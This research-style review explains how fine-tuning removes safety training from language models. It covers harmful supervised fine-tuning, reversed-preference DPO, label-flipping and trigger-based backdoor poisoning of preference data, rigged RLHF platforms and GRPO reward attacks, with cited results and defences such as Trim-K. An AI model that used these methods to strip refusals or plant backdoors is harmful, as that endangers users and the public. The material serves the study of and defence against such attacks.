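# Fine-tuning language models toward harm with reversed preferences and harmful rewards

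## How fine-tuning changes a safety-trained model

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. After pretraining alone, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to prefer safe answers to harmful ones. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Customers use it to adapt a model to their own task, and an attacker can use it to remove the refusals.

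Researchers have mostly studied the simplest attack, supervised harmful fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written harmful answers. In a reversed-preference attack, the attacker shows the model pairs of answers and marks the harmful answer as better than the refusal. In a reward-based attack, the model generates its own answers and the harmful ones earn the higher reward. To compare these attacks, we need to know how much data, computing and effort each one requires and how much of its ability the model keeps. The model's ability matters because a model that no longer refuses but has lost the ability to reason is of little use to someone who wants to do harm.

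### Where refusals sit

Safety training uses the same methods as the attacks. Developers usually combine supervised training on good answers with preference-based methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). RLHF rewards the kind of answer that human raters favoured. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to dispreferred ones without a separate reward model.

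Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined what safety training changes in two open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT. Given harmful requests, both models opened with the same one or two stock refusal phrases about 96% of the time. The researchers then forced the pretrained versions, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal phrase. The most effective phrase cut the share of test requests that received harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Much of what looks like safety can therefore come from the first few words of an answer. The researchers also compared the word-by-word predictions of the safety-trained and pretrained models on harmful answers, and found that they differed a great deal over the first few tokens (the word fragments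 in which a model writes) and far less after that.

A little arithmetic shows why this can pass for safety. Write $x$ for the request and $h$ for a harmful answer whose first token is $h_1$. Then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the whole product is close to zero, even if the second factor stays where pretraining left it. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training stops there. People who write example answers do not write ones that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. And in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it hardly ever incurs a penalty for what would have followed.

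The same account explains why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. A safety-trained model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, so training on such answers produces the largest errors, and the largest corrections to the weights, at the opening. The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and tracked the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully according to a judge. It rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. In a separate run, they penalised changes to the first five tokens most heavily, and the success rate reached only 4.6%, against 88.9% without the penalty. This is fairly direct evidence that the early tokens account for much of the effect, at least in these two seven-billion-parameter models.

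*RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during training on ten synthetic harmful examples. As training went on, harmful inputs activated the model's refusal-related directions less, and the directions themselves shifted. Harmless training data can also weaken refusals, apparently through a different mechanism. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that the internal representation of safety survives harmless fine-tuning, and that the damage occurs in the late layers that turn this representation into a refusal. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of why harmless training weakens safety. The first updates may avoid the parameters that matter for safety, but the curvature of the training objective bends later updates towards them. Under the theory's three conditions, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training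 time, so safety would visibly change little at first and then decline steeply.

### What each kind of training needs

In supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies requests together with finished answers. Training looks for the change in weights, $\Delta\theta$, that makes those answers most probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is a request (with any standing instructions), $a_i$ is its written answer and $\theta$ is the original weights. Fine-tuning can require little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. However, an attacker must already have the harmful answers. The model imitates them, so training on weak answers will presumably teach it to give weak answers.

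Preference training needs a prompt with two answers, one better and one worse, as in the format that OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* prescribes. The trainer only has to rank the answers, not write an ideal one. A reversed-preference attack marks the refusal as the worse answer. It still needs a harmful answer for every prompt, so in theory it saves the attacker no writing, but it adds an explicit signal against refusing, which plain imitation lacks. An attacker may also swap the labels on some of the pairs in data that somebody else will train on (label flipping). Direct preference optimization (DPO) normally keeps the new model close to a frozen copy of the original, the reference model, which limits how far training can move the model in either direction.

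In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies prompts and a scoring rule instead of written answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a hosted product that samples several answers (which researchers call rollouts) to each prompt, scores them with the customer's rule (the grader) and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In a reward-based attack, the scorer is a judge, a model or classifier that rates how harmful an answer is. The attacked model generates the harmful text, so the attacker supplies a way to score harmful answers instead of writing them.

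OpenAI warns its customers that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve through this kind of training, because it produces no successful answers to reinforce. By this logic, a model that always refused harmful requests would be immune. The safety-trained Llama and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to 1.5% and 1.8% of harmful requests, respectively, before any attack, so their refusals were not quite complete.

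Most published attacks train the model to imitate example answers. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended, lists 23 attacks, the latest from October 2025. One uses DPO alongside supervised training. Two use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to one prompt against their group average. Claims about the less common methods therefore rest on far fewer experiments.

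### Holding the weights and renting the training

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. An attacker who downloads them can choose the data, the training method and the amount of training, and the developer cannot inspect any of it or take the model back.

Other developers keep the weights private and sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer uploads data, the provider trains the model on it, and the customer can then use the fine-tuned model. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the customer controls only the uploaded data, while the provider controls the training procedure and may filter or modify the data. Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the customer slightly more control, because the customer also writes the grader.

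The provider can intervene at several points. OpenAI screens the training file before a reinforcement job starts. After a preference-training job, it tests the finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. These checks also catch customers who mean no harm but collect data from real use and upload it without noticing the harmful part. Huang and colleagues consider such accidents more common than deliberate misuse.

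A provider can also close its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out organisations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. On 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will lose access to new training jobs, but models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. The closure applies only to OpenAI's self-serve platform and does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

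### The attacks of 2023

Several groups reported in October and November 2023 that a small amount of harmful data could undo safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat through its open weights, using 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. A GPT-4 judge then scored the models' answers to 330 different harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful score.

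| Model | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open weights) | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 cents. The Llama model needed about 50 examples to lose most of its safety behavior, still far fewer than the thousands or millions that developers use for safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models less safe. One pass over Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass over a similar set called Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%.

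The hosted half of this result is out of date. Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and other large providers responded by filtering uploaded data, which defeated the original form of the attack. The 88.8% was measured on the service as it stood in 2023, so it is weak evidence of what a customer could do today. The open-weight half has held up better. *RefusalGuard* shows that ten harmful examples are still enough to degrade refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the survey by Huang and colleagues includes a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues in which harmful fine-tuning affected larger models more.

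### Measuring harm

All these percentages depend on a set of test requests and on a judge. Studies of reversed-preference and reward-based attacks draw on a handful of benchmarks:

- AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions.
- HEx-PHI, the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues assembled in 2023 from 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit.
- HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that comes with its own classifier as the fixed judge.
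- StrongREJECT, which also prescribes a single scoring method so that results from different papers are comparable.
- Sorry-Bench, a set of unsafe requests that measures refusal category by category.

Studies differ much more in how they judge answers than in which requests they use. Some report the share of answers that a moderation model flags, and others use GPT-4 to score answers on a five-point scale. The crudest method searches each answer for refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that 23 did not define harm and five had developed their own definition.

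The same team then scored a fixed set of answers with eight different judges. They collected the 2,080 answers by running two attacks on two Llama models with the AdvBench instructions. One of the attacks, which works through the prompt, rarely succeeded. When a judge scored its answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or more counted as success, and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Qi and colleagues used the stricter threshold in 2023, so the harmfulness rates in the table above are, if anything, low.

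Judges can also disagree about which model is more vulnerable. On the same answers, the HarmBench classifier put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found hardly any difference between the two models. The classifier had missed fake news and fake reviews, and the moderation tool had flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a larger reversal from an earlier jailbreak study, in which a rule-based judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

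Using more judges does not clearly help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found many judges close to random guessing on some combinations of attack and model, and averaging their scores did not bring them into line with human assessments. High agreement between judges can mislead as well. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement overstates consistency when most answers fall into one class, and the data of Wan and colleagues fit the warning. Their eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers to the prompt-based attack, or 89%. But 39 of the 48 answers that the human annotator counted as harmful were among the 112 on which the judges split. (There was only one annotator, so the human labels are themselves a single opinion.)

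Disagreement between judges matters less when fine-tuning has a large effect. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that edits the model itself, removing the internal direction that mediates refusal. Most judges counted most of its answers as successes, and all eight scored it higher than the prompt-based attack, by 58 to 91 percentage points. So a jump from 2% to 90% after fine-tuning almost certainly reflects a real change in the model, whichever judge is used. But a gap between 80% for one attack and 90% for another, measured in separate papers with separate judges, may not reflect any real difference. For reward-based attacks, the score may also be too high if the same judge supplies the reward and does the final evaluation, because training may have taught the model to exploit that judge's mistakes.

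A model can also comply with a harmful request without giving an answer that could cause harm. Judges that search only for refusal phrases count rambling or useless answers as successes, and overtrained models can produce such answers. When Qi and colleagues trained on harmless data for longer in 2023, the harmfulness rate did not always keep rising, and they suspected that overfitting had made the models worse at answering harmful requests too. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that mixing more harmful data into a training set barely changed the model's accuracy on the customer's task. That task was deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion, which a model could still do equally well after losing much of its ability.

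## What flipping preference labels does to a model

DPO trains a model to favour whichever answer in a pair is labelled preferred, even if the other answer is better. Whoever controls the labels therefore controls which answers the model learns to favour. The effect of swapping a single label follows exactly from the DPO loss.

### The loss and the swap

Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the dispreferred answer $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). DPO compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with the frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The comparison comes down to one number:

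$$d(\theta) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The first term grows as training makes the preferred answer more probable, and the second grows as training makes the dispreferred answer more probable. So $d$ measures how far the model has moved toward the preferred answer, relative to the reference model. When training starts, the two models are identical and $d = 0$. The loss for the pair is

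$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma(\beta d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a large positive $d$ brings the loss close to zero. The trainer chooses $\beta$, a positive number that sets how closely the new model must stay to the reference model.

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)\,\nabla d$$

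Swapping the label exchanges the two answers and turns $d$ into $-d$. The gradient for the swapped pair, still written in terms of the original $d$, is

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{flip}} = +\beta\,\sigma(\beta d)\,\nabla d$$

Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$ for every $z$, subtracting one gradient from the other leaves

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{flip}} - \nabla \ell = \beta\,\nabla d$$

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves this identity for any model whose probabilities are differentiable in its weights, which includes neural language models.

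The quantity $\beta \nabla d$ is the distance between two pushes in opposite directions, so it doesn't measure the strength of either one. The strength of each push depends on how far the model has already moved. The table shows the size of each push, as a multiple of $\nabla d$, for $\beta = 0.1$.

| $d$ | Push toward $y_w$ with the original label | Push toward $y_l$ with the swapped label |
|---|---|---|
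| +20 | 0.012 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.012 |
| −40 | 0.098 | 0.002 |

The sizes of the two pushes always add up to $\beta$. At the start of training the pushes are equal and opposite, so swapping the label reverses the first step. As the swapped label takes effect, $d$ falls below zero and the push from that label shrinks, from 0.05 at the start to about 0.012 at $d = -20$.

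At $d = -20$, the odds of the original winner against the original loser have fallen by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The change per token can still be small. If the entire change came from a 200-token losing answer becoming more probable, and were spread evenly over it, each token would become only about 10% more probable. How much of its force the swapped label loses depends on the product $\beta d$, so with $\beta = 0.5$ it would lose the same fraction by $d = -4$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the labels move the model far from the reference model before their force fades.

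### When the attacker owns the training run

In a reversed-preference attack, every pair pushes the model toward the harmful answer, and nobody else's data pulls back.

We can work out where such training would end if it ran perfectly. DPO assumes that a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ explains the preferences, so that people prefer one answer to another with probability $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Yang and colleagues restate the known solution for the ideal model:

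$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Swapping every label turns each preference probability $p$ into $1 - p$, which has the same effect as replacing $r$ with $-r$. Suppose a developer had used DPO to turn an earlier model $\pi_0$ into the safe model, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}} \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. An attacker who ran the same training from the safe model with every label swapped would get

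$$\pi_{\text{rev}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-r/\beta} \propto \pi_0$$

So a perfect reversal undoes the preference training and returns the earlier model. With a smaller $\beta$, the reversed model would prefer harmful answers more than the earlier model did. Real attacks don't match this calculation exactly, because developers mix DPO with supervised examples and other methods, attackers do not have the developer's preference data, and a short training run stops well before the ideal solution. Still, the calculation explains why reversal needs no new method. It also shows that a reversal can work without any training. In emulated disalignment, which Zhou and colleagues described in 2024, an attacker combines the predictions of a pretrained model and its safety-trained version during decoding to move the output away from what safety training added.

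Because $d$ is a difference, the loss falls when the harmful answer becomes more probable, but it falls just as much when the refusal becomes less probable and the harmful answer's probability stays the same. This is a weakness for an attacker, since the probability taken from the refusal may go to text that neither refuses nor helps, such as rambling or repetition. Supervised harmful fine-tuning doesn't have this weakness, because its loss falls only if the harmful answer becomes more probable. The weakness may partly explain why DPO did worst in a direct comparison of attack methods.

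In *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs* (2024), Yi and colleagues tried full reversal on open models. They used supervised fine-tuning and a preference method they called reverse preference optimization, which trained models to favour harmful content. They reported that this kind of fine-tuning could undermine the safeguards of capable open models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

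Preference training can weaken a model's refusals even without reversed labels. A 2026 study found that training a model to prefer answers over refusals on harmless requests also weakened its refusal of harmful ones. This is not strictly a reversed-preference attack, because no harmful answer is labeled as preferred.

### When someone else trains on the data

In label flipping, whoever trains on the altered data chooses the reference model, $\beta$ and the length of training, and most of the labels are still correct. This usually produces a model that never learns to be safe, whereas full reversal makes a safe model unsafe.

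The same formulas show what a minority of bad labels can do. Take a group of pairs that the model treats alike, with a share $p$ of the labels swapped. The correct labels push with total strength $(1-p)\,\beta\sigma(-\beta d)$ and the swapped ones push back with $p\,\beta\sigma(\beta d)$. Training settles where the two are equal:

$$d^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the balance point is about +29 when 5% of the labels are swapped, +11 when 25% are swapped and 0 when half are. So bad labels scattered evenly through a dataset weaken the intended preference but do not reverse it until they are in the majority. An attacker who can change only a few labels has more effect by concentrating them on one kind of prompt, where they can form a majority.

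Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tested scattered and concentrated flips on Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, three open models with about seven billion parameters each. Their data came from a set of 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness released by Anthropic. In one attack they only swapped labels. In the other they also added a fixed trigger to the end of each affected prompt, which creates a backdoor that makes the model answer harmfully when the trigger appears. Every pair with the trigger has swapped labels, so $p$ is 100% among those pairs, however small a share of the dataset they make up.

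The results fit the arithmetic. With a trigger and randomly chosen pairs, the attack needed 4–5% of the data. Without a trigger, flipping a carefully chosen quarter of the data had the same effect as flipping about half of it at random. Even the carefully chosen flips were clearly less effective than random flips with a trigger. The researchers call 25% "impractical in a real-world setting".

Picking the pairs that a cleanly trained model has learned most firmly lowered the share of the data needed for a backdoor to about 0.5%, or roughly 212 pairs. The table gives GPT-4's harmfulness ratings (from 1 to 5) for Llama 2 after five passes through the data.

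| Share of pairs flipped, with trigger | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By GPT-4's ratings, 0.5% of selected pairs had as much effect as 4% of random ones. The study also used a reward model trained on clean data, which showed a smaller gain from selection. Its scores were 2.46 for 0.5% of selected pairs, 3.02 for 4% of random pairs, and 4.26 for 5%. The figures are also noisy. The random attack scored lower at 5% than at 4% on GPT-4's scale, and there were only 200 test prompts. Selection clearly helps, but it would be generous to say that it needs only one-eighth as much data.

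The 0.5% figure is harder to reach in practice because the attacker has to edit prompts as well as labels, which a hired annotator normally cannot do, and needs a clean DPO run on the same model to rank the pairs. The ranking transferred poorly between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% most influential pairs, but Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either.

In earlier work, choosing which labels to flip had not made attacks more effective against the older pipeline, in which developers train a separate reward model and then optimise the language model against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages make PPO more robust to selective attacks. They found no such difference for random flips, which worked against both methods at around 4–5% of the data with a trigger.

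Filtering the data mostly failed to find the flipped pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters from image classification that look for poisoned examples with unusual internal representations, unusual gradients or high loss. None separated the flipped pairs from the clean ones. Removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the selected flips but missed most of the random ones.

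*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes an attack built into the training software rather than the dataset. In its scenario, a user uploads preference data to a training platform to make a model less hateful. A hidden classifier in the platform finds the pairs about hate speech and swaps the labels on some or all of them. The platform leaves other users' tasks alone, so most people would see normal behaviour.

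The experiment used 6,192 pairs, a quarter of which concerned hate speech. The researchers flipped the labels on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the hate speech pairs, which changed between about 6% and 25% of the whole dataset. They trained reward models on the altered data, then used them to train three versions of GPT-2, an old family of small language models, with PPO. Yang and colleagues show a close counterpart of the flip identity for this pipeline, in which swapping a label shifts the reward model's gradient by the difference between the gradients of the two answers' rewards. How much this damages the language model then depends on the PPO stage.

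Swapping the targeted labels had little effect on the reward models' overall accuracy. With a quarter of them swapped, one reward model fell from 65.7% to 63.7% and the other from 66.7% to 65.6%. With all of them swapped, accuracy fell to 59.1% and 63.4%, respectively. A user who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack. Yet even the lowest setting noticeably changed the language models' answers, and a clean reward model scored them lower than the answers from before the attack.

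This is weak evidence about harm. All the language models had fewer than a billion parameters, and only a clean reward model scored their answers. That reward model ranked about two-thirds of test pairs correctly. In the largest model, the fully altered data seemed to make the writing worse more than it made it hateful. The study does show that flips can concentrate on a topic without a trigger if someone with access to the whole dataset chooses them.

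### How few flips would be enough

These experiments show what particular attacks achieved. They cannot show the smallest number of flips that would work, or whether some number is too small for any attacker. Yang and colleagues answer both questions for a simplified class of models, in which the probability of an answer is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\psi(x,y')\cdot\theta}}$$

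Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed feature vector of the prompt and answer, with norm at most 1, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. This log-linear model resembles a neural network in which only the final layer can change. When we subtract the log-probabilities of two answers, the sum in the denominator cancels, so $\nabla d$ is the difference between their features, $\Delta\psi$, which does not depend on $\theta$. Swapping a label therefore adds the same vector, $\beta\Delta\psi$, to the gradient throughout training.

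Choosing labels to flip then becomes a problem of adding vectors. Suppose an attacker wants training to end at weights $\theta^\dagger$, where the clean loss has gradient $g^\dagger$. The loss in this analysis includes a quadratic penalty that gives it a single minimum, so training will end at $\theta^\dagger$ if the flipped pairs' vectors add up to $-g^\dagger$ and cancel the clean gradient. If the sum misses $-g^\dagger$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the trained weights land within $\varepsilon/m$ of $\theta^\dagger$, where $m$ measures how sharply the loss curves.

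No vector $\beta\Delta\psi$ can be longer than $2\beta$. The attacker therefore needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

flips. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a clean gradient of length 6 at the target, an exact attack would need at least 30. Because the loss sums over all pairs, $g^\dagger$ normally grows with the dataset, and so does this minimum. Results about label flipping therefore make more sense as shares of a dataset than as counts. Yang and colleagues contrast flipping with adding new pairs, for which earlier theory by Nika and colleagues found that the number needed grows in proportion to the original dataset. Flipping may still suit an attacker better, since it leaves the size of the dataset unchanged.

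Pathmanathan and colleagues found that Llama 2 became more vulnerable as $\beta$ fell. The formula suggests the opposite, that a smaller $\beta$ protects the model because each flip does less, but only because it holds $g^\dagger$ fixed. A smaller $\beta$ also weakens the correct labels, and the balance point $d^*$ grows in proportion to $1/\beta$, so bad labels that dominate a group of pairs can take the model further from the reference model.

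Whether an attack is possible at all also depends on how varied the data is. If the flipped pairs' vectors point in the same direction, their effects add up, and if they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel. Yang and colleagues turn this into a certificate. Let $B$ be the length of the longest vector and $\mu$ the largest overlap between any two (from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones). No set of $K$ flips can reach the target if

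$$(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert - \varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

With $B = 1$, ten flips can cancel a gradient of length up to 10 if the vectors all line up, but only about 3.2 if they are unrelated. Passing this test is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a dataset that fails it may still be safe.

Finding the best set of flips is computationally hard in general, so the team designed two approximate search methods. On 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods recovered exactly the seven flips the team had planted. A model retrained on the flipped labels was about 19 times further from the clean model than from the intended target. This confirms the mathematics but is a mild test of the danger, because the team built each problem to have a solution, let the attacker see the model's features, and chose a target that was not a harmful model.

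In a neural network the flip identity still holds, but $\nabla d$ changes as the weights change, so an attacker can't compute the effect of a flip once and reuse it. Doing the calculation at the target weights would show only that training could stay there, not that it would get there from its starting point. The theorem therefore explains why flips are powerful but doesn't predict how many an attack on a real language model would need.

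*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) asks how far an attacker can reduce the number of flips by choosing them well. The attacker is an annotator who sees the prompts and answers but can change only the labels. The paper analyses a reward model that scores each answer as a weighted sum of $n$ fixed features and is trained on $N$ pairs. The trained model depends on the labels only through $n$ weighted sums, so many different sets of labels produce exactly the same model. If $N$ is much larger than $n$, an attacker who has one set of flips can often find a smaller set with the same effect. The paper treats this as an optimisation problem and derives lower and upper bounds on the smallest number of flips needed. It also proves that, as long as the features stay fixed, attacking a model with richer features takes at least as many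 flips.

To test the method on language models, researchers started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the preference labels to make a model write longer answers. They then searched for smaller sets of flips to replace it and trained three models of different sizes with DPO on each version of the data. The method needed 8–13% fewer flips on a safety dataset of 73,907 pairs and 20–30% fewer on a dataset of 160,800 pairs. At best, it reduced the share of flipped labels from 5% to about 3.5%. It saved no flips on a small dataset with fewer training pairs than the models had features, as the theory predicts.

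The attacks that flipped fewer labels were sometimes less effective. On the largest dataset, the smallest model's answers grew by 55% under the original attack but by only 27% under the one with fewer flips. The theory also assumes that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label smoothly and that the victim trains to the exact optimum. Longer answers are a convenient target because they are easy to measure and safety training does little to prevent them. It is an open question whether an attacker could save as many flips when teaching a model to prefer harmful answers.

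### Deleting the most dangerous pairs

A defender can use the same fixed vectors that help the attacker. Yang, Xu and Lai, who also proved the flip theorem, published a defence in October 2026, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. In a log-linear model, swapping a pair's label shifts the gradient by a vector of length $\beta\lVert\Delta\psi\rVert$. A swap reverses the direction of $\Delta\psi$ but doesn't change its length, so the defender can calculate the length of the shift for every pair without knowing which labels are genuine.

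The method, Trim-K, starts from $K$, the defender's upper bound on how many labels an attacker may have swapped. It ranks the pairs by score, deletes the $K$ highest and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. It doesn't try to identify the swapped pairs, and it deletes correctly labeled pairs along with them. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps the high-scoring pairs but gives them less weight.

For any attack with at most $K$ flips among $N$ pairs, Yang and colleagues bound the difference between the gradient under Trim-K and the gradient of clean DPO on the full data:

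$$\text{difference} \le \text{(error from deleting clean pairs)} + \frac{K}{N-K}\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the highest score among the pairs that remain. The second term covers the flips that survive the deletion. Dividing the bound by the curvature of the loss limits how far the trained weights can differ from the clean ones, however long training runs. If the curvature is small, the limit is loose. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model tightens the limit, but it also pulls the model away from what clean DPO would have learned.

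This guarantee bounds the damage but does not prove that deleting pairs is better than keeping them. For undefended DPO, an attacker with $K$ flips can shift the gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $N$. The bound that Yang and colleagues derive for Trim-K from the scores alone contains that same sum plus further terms, so it is never smaller. The evidence for trimming is therefore mostly experimental.

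The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford dataset and flipped 30% of them, which the researchers describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each model diverged from one trained on clean data, with zero as a perfect score. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, ordinary DPO diverged by 0.155, Soft-Trim-K by 0.064 and Trim-K by 0.018. This attack suits Trim-K best because it flips the pairs that Trim-K deletes.

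The advantage was much smaller against one of the team's own search methods, which picks flips to reach a chosen target. With the added penalty, Trim-K diverged by 0.118 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.123, which are 9% and 5% less than the 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty and no trimming. On this and two other preference datasets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels. With fewer flips, losing honest data could do more harm than the attack would have done.

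The guarantee also fails if the defender sets $K$ below the true number of flips, which is unknown for real datasets. Setting $K$ too high discards more good data. The proofs cover log-linear models whose weights stay in a bounded region during training, and the tests on nonlinear models are preliminary and use small models. The defense doesn't help against a full reversal, where the attacker does the training or supplies every pair, because $K$ then equals $N$ and deleting the suspect pairs would leave nothing to train on.

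## How reinforcement learning rewards harmful answers

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers instead of using preference pairs, so a defence like Trim-K has no pairs to delete. Several published attacks use GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model on mathematics problems. GRPO accepts any numerical score, including one that is higher for more harmful answers.

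### One step, with numbers

A step starts with a prompt $x$, to which the model writes a group of $G$ answers. The judge gives each answer $y_i$ a score $r_i$, and GRPO converts the scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer that beats the group's average gets a positive advantage, and one that falls below it gets a negative advantage. Suppose the model writes four answers that score 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first three answers get an advantage of about −0.58 and the fourth gets about +1.73. (This follows the convention of Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, who divide by the size of the group when they compute the standard deviation. Dividing by one less gives −0.5 and +1.5.)

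The first update then moves the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \cdot \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of answer $i$ and $|y_i|$ is the answer's length. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage, so the judge only has to score whole answers. *DeepSeekMath* puts supervised fine-tuning in the same form, with written answers in place of sampled ones and the number 1 in place of $A_i$. GRPO therefore resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, except that each answer has its own weight and the weight can be negative.

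The trainer can reuse one group of answers for several updates, and the full objective limits how far these updates go:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Once this ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the rewarded direction, clipping removes further gain from that token. The last term is an optional penalty, with strength $\beta$, for diverging from the reference model. In an attack, the reference model is the safety-trained model, so the penalty pulls the updated model toward refusals. An attacker who runs the training can omit the penalty, but on a hosted service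 the provider decides whether to include it.

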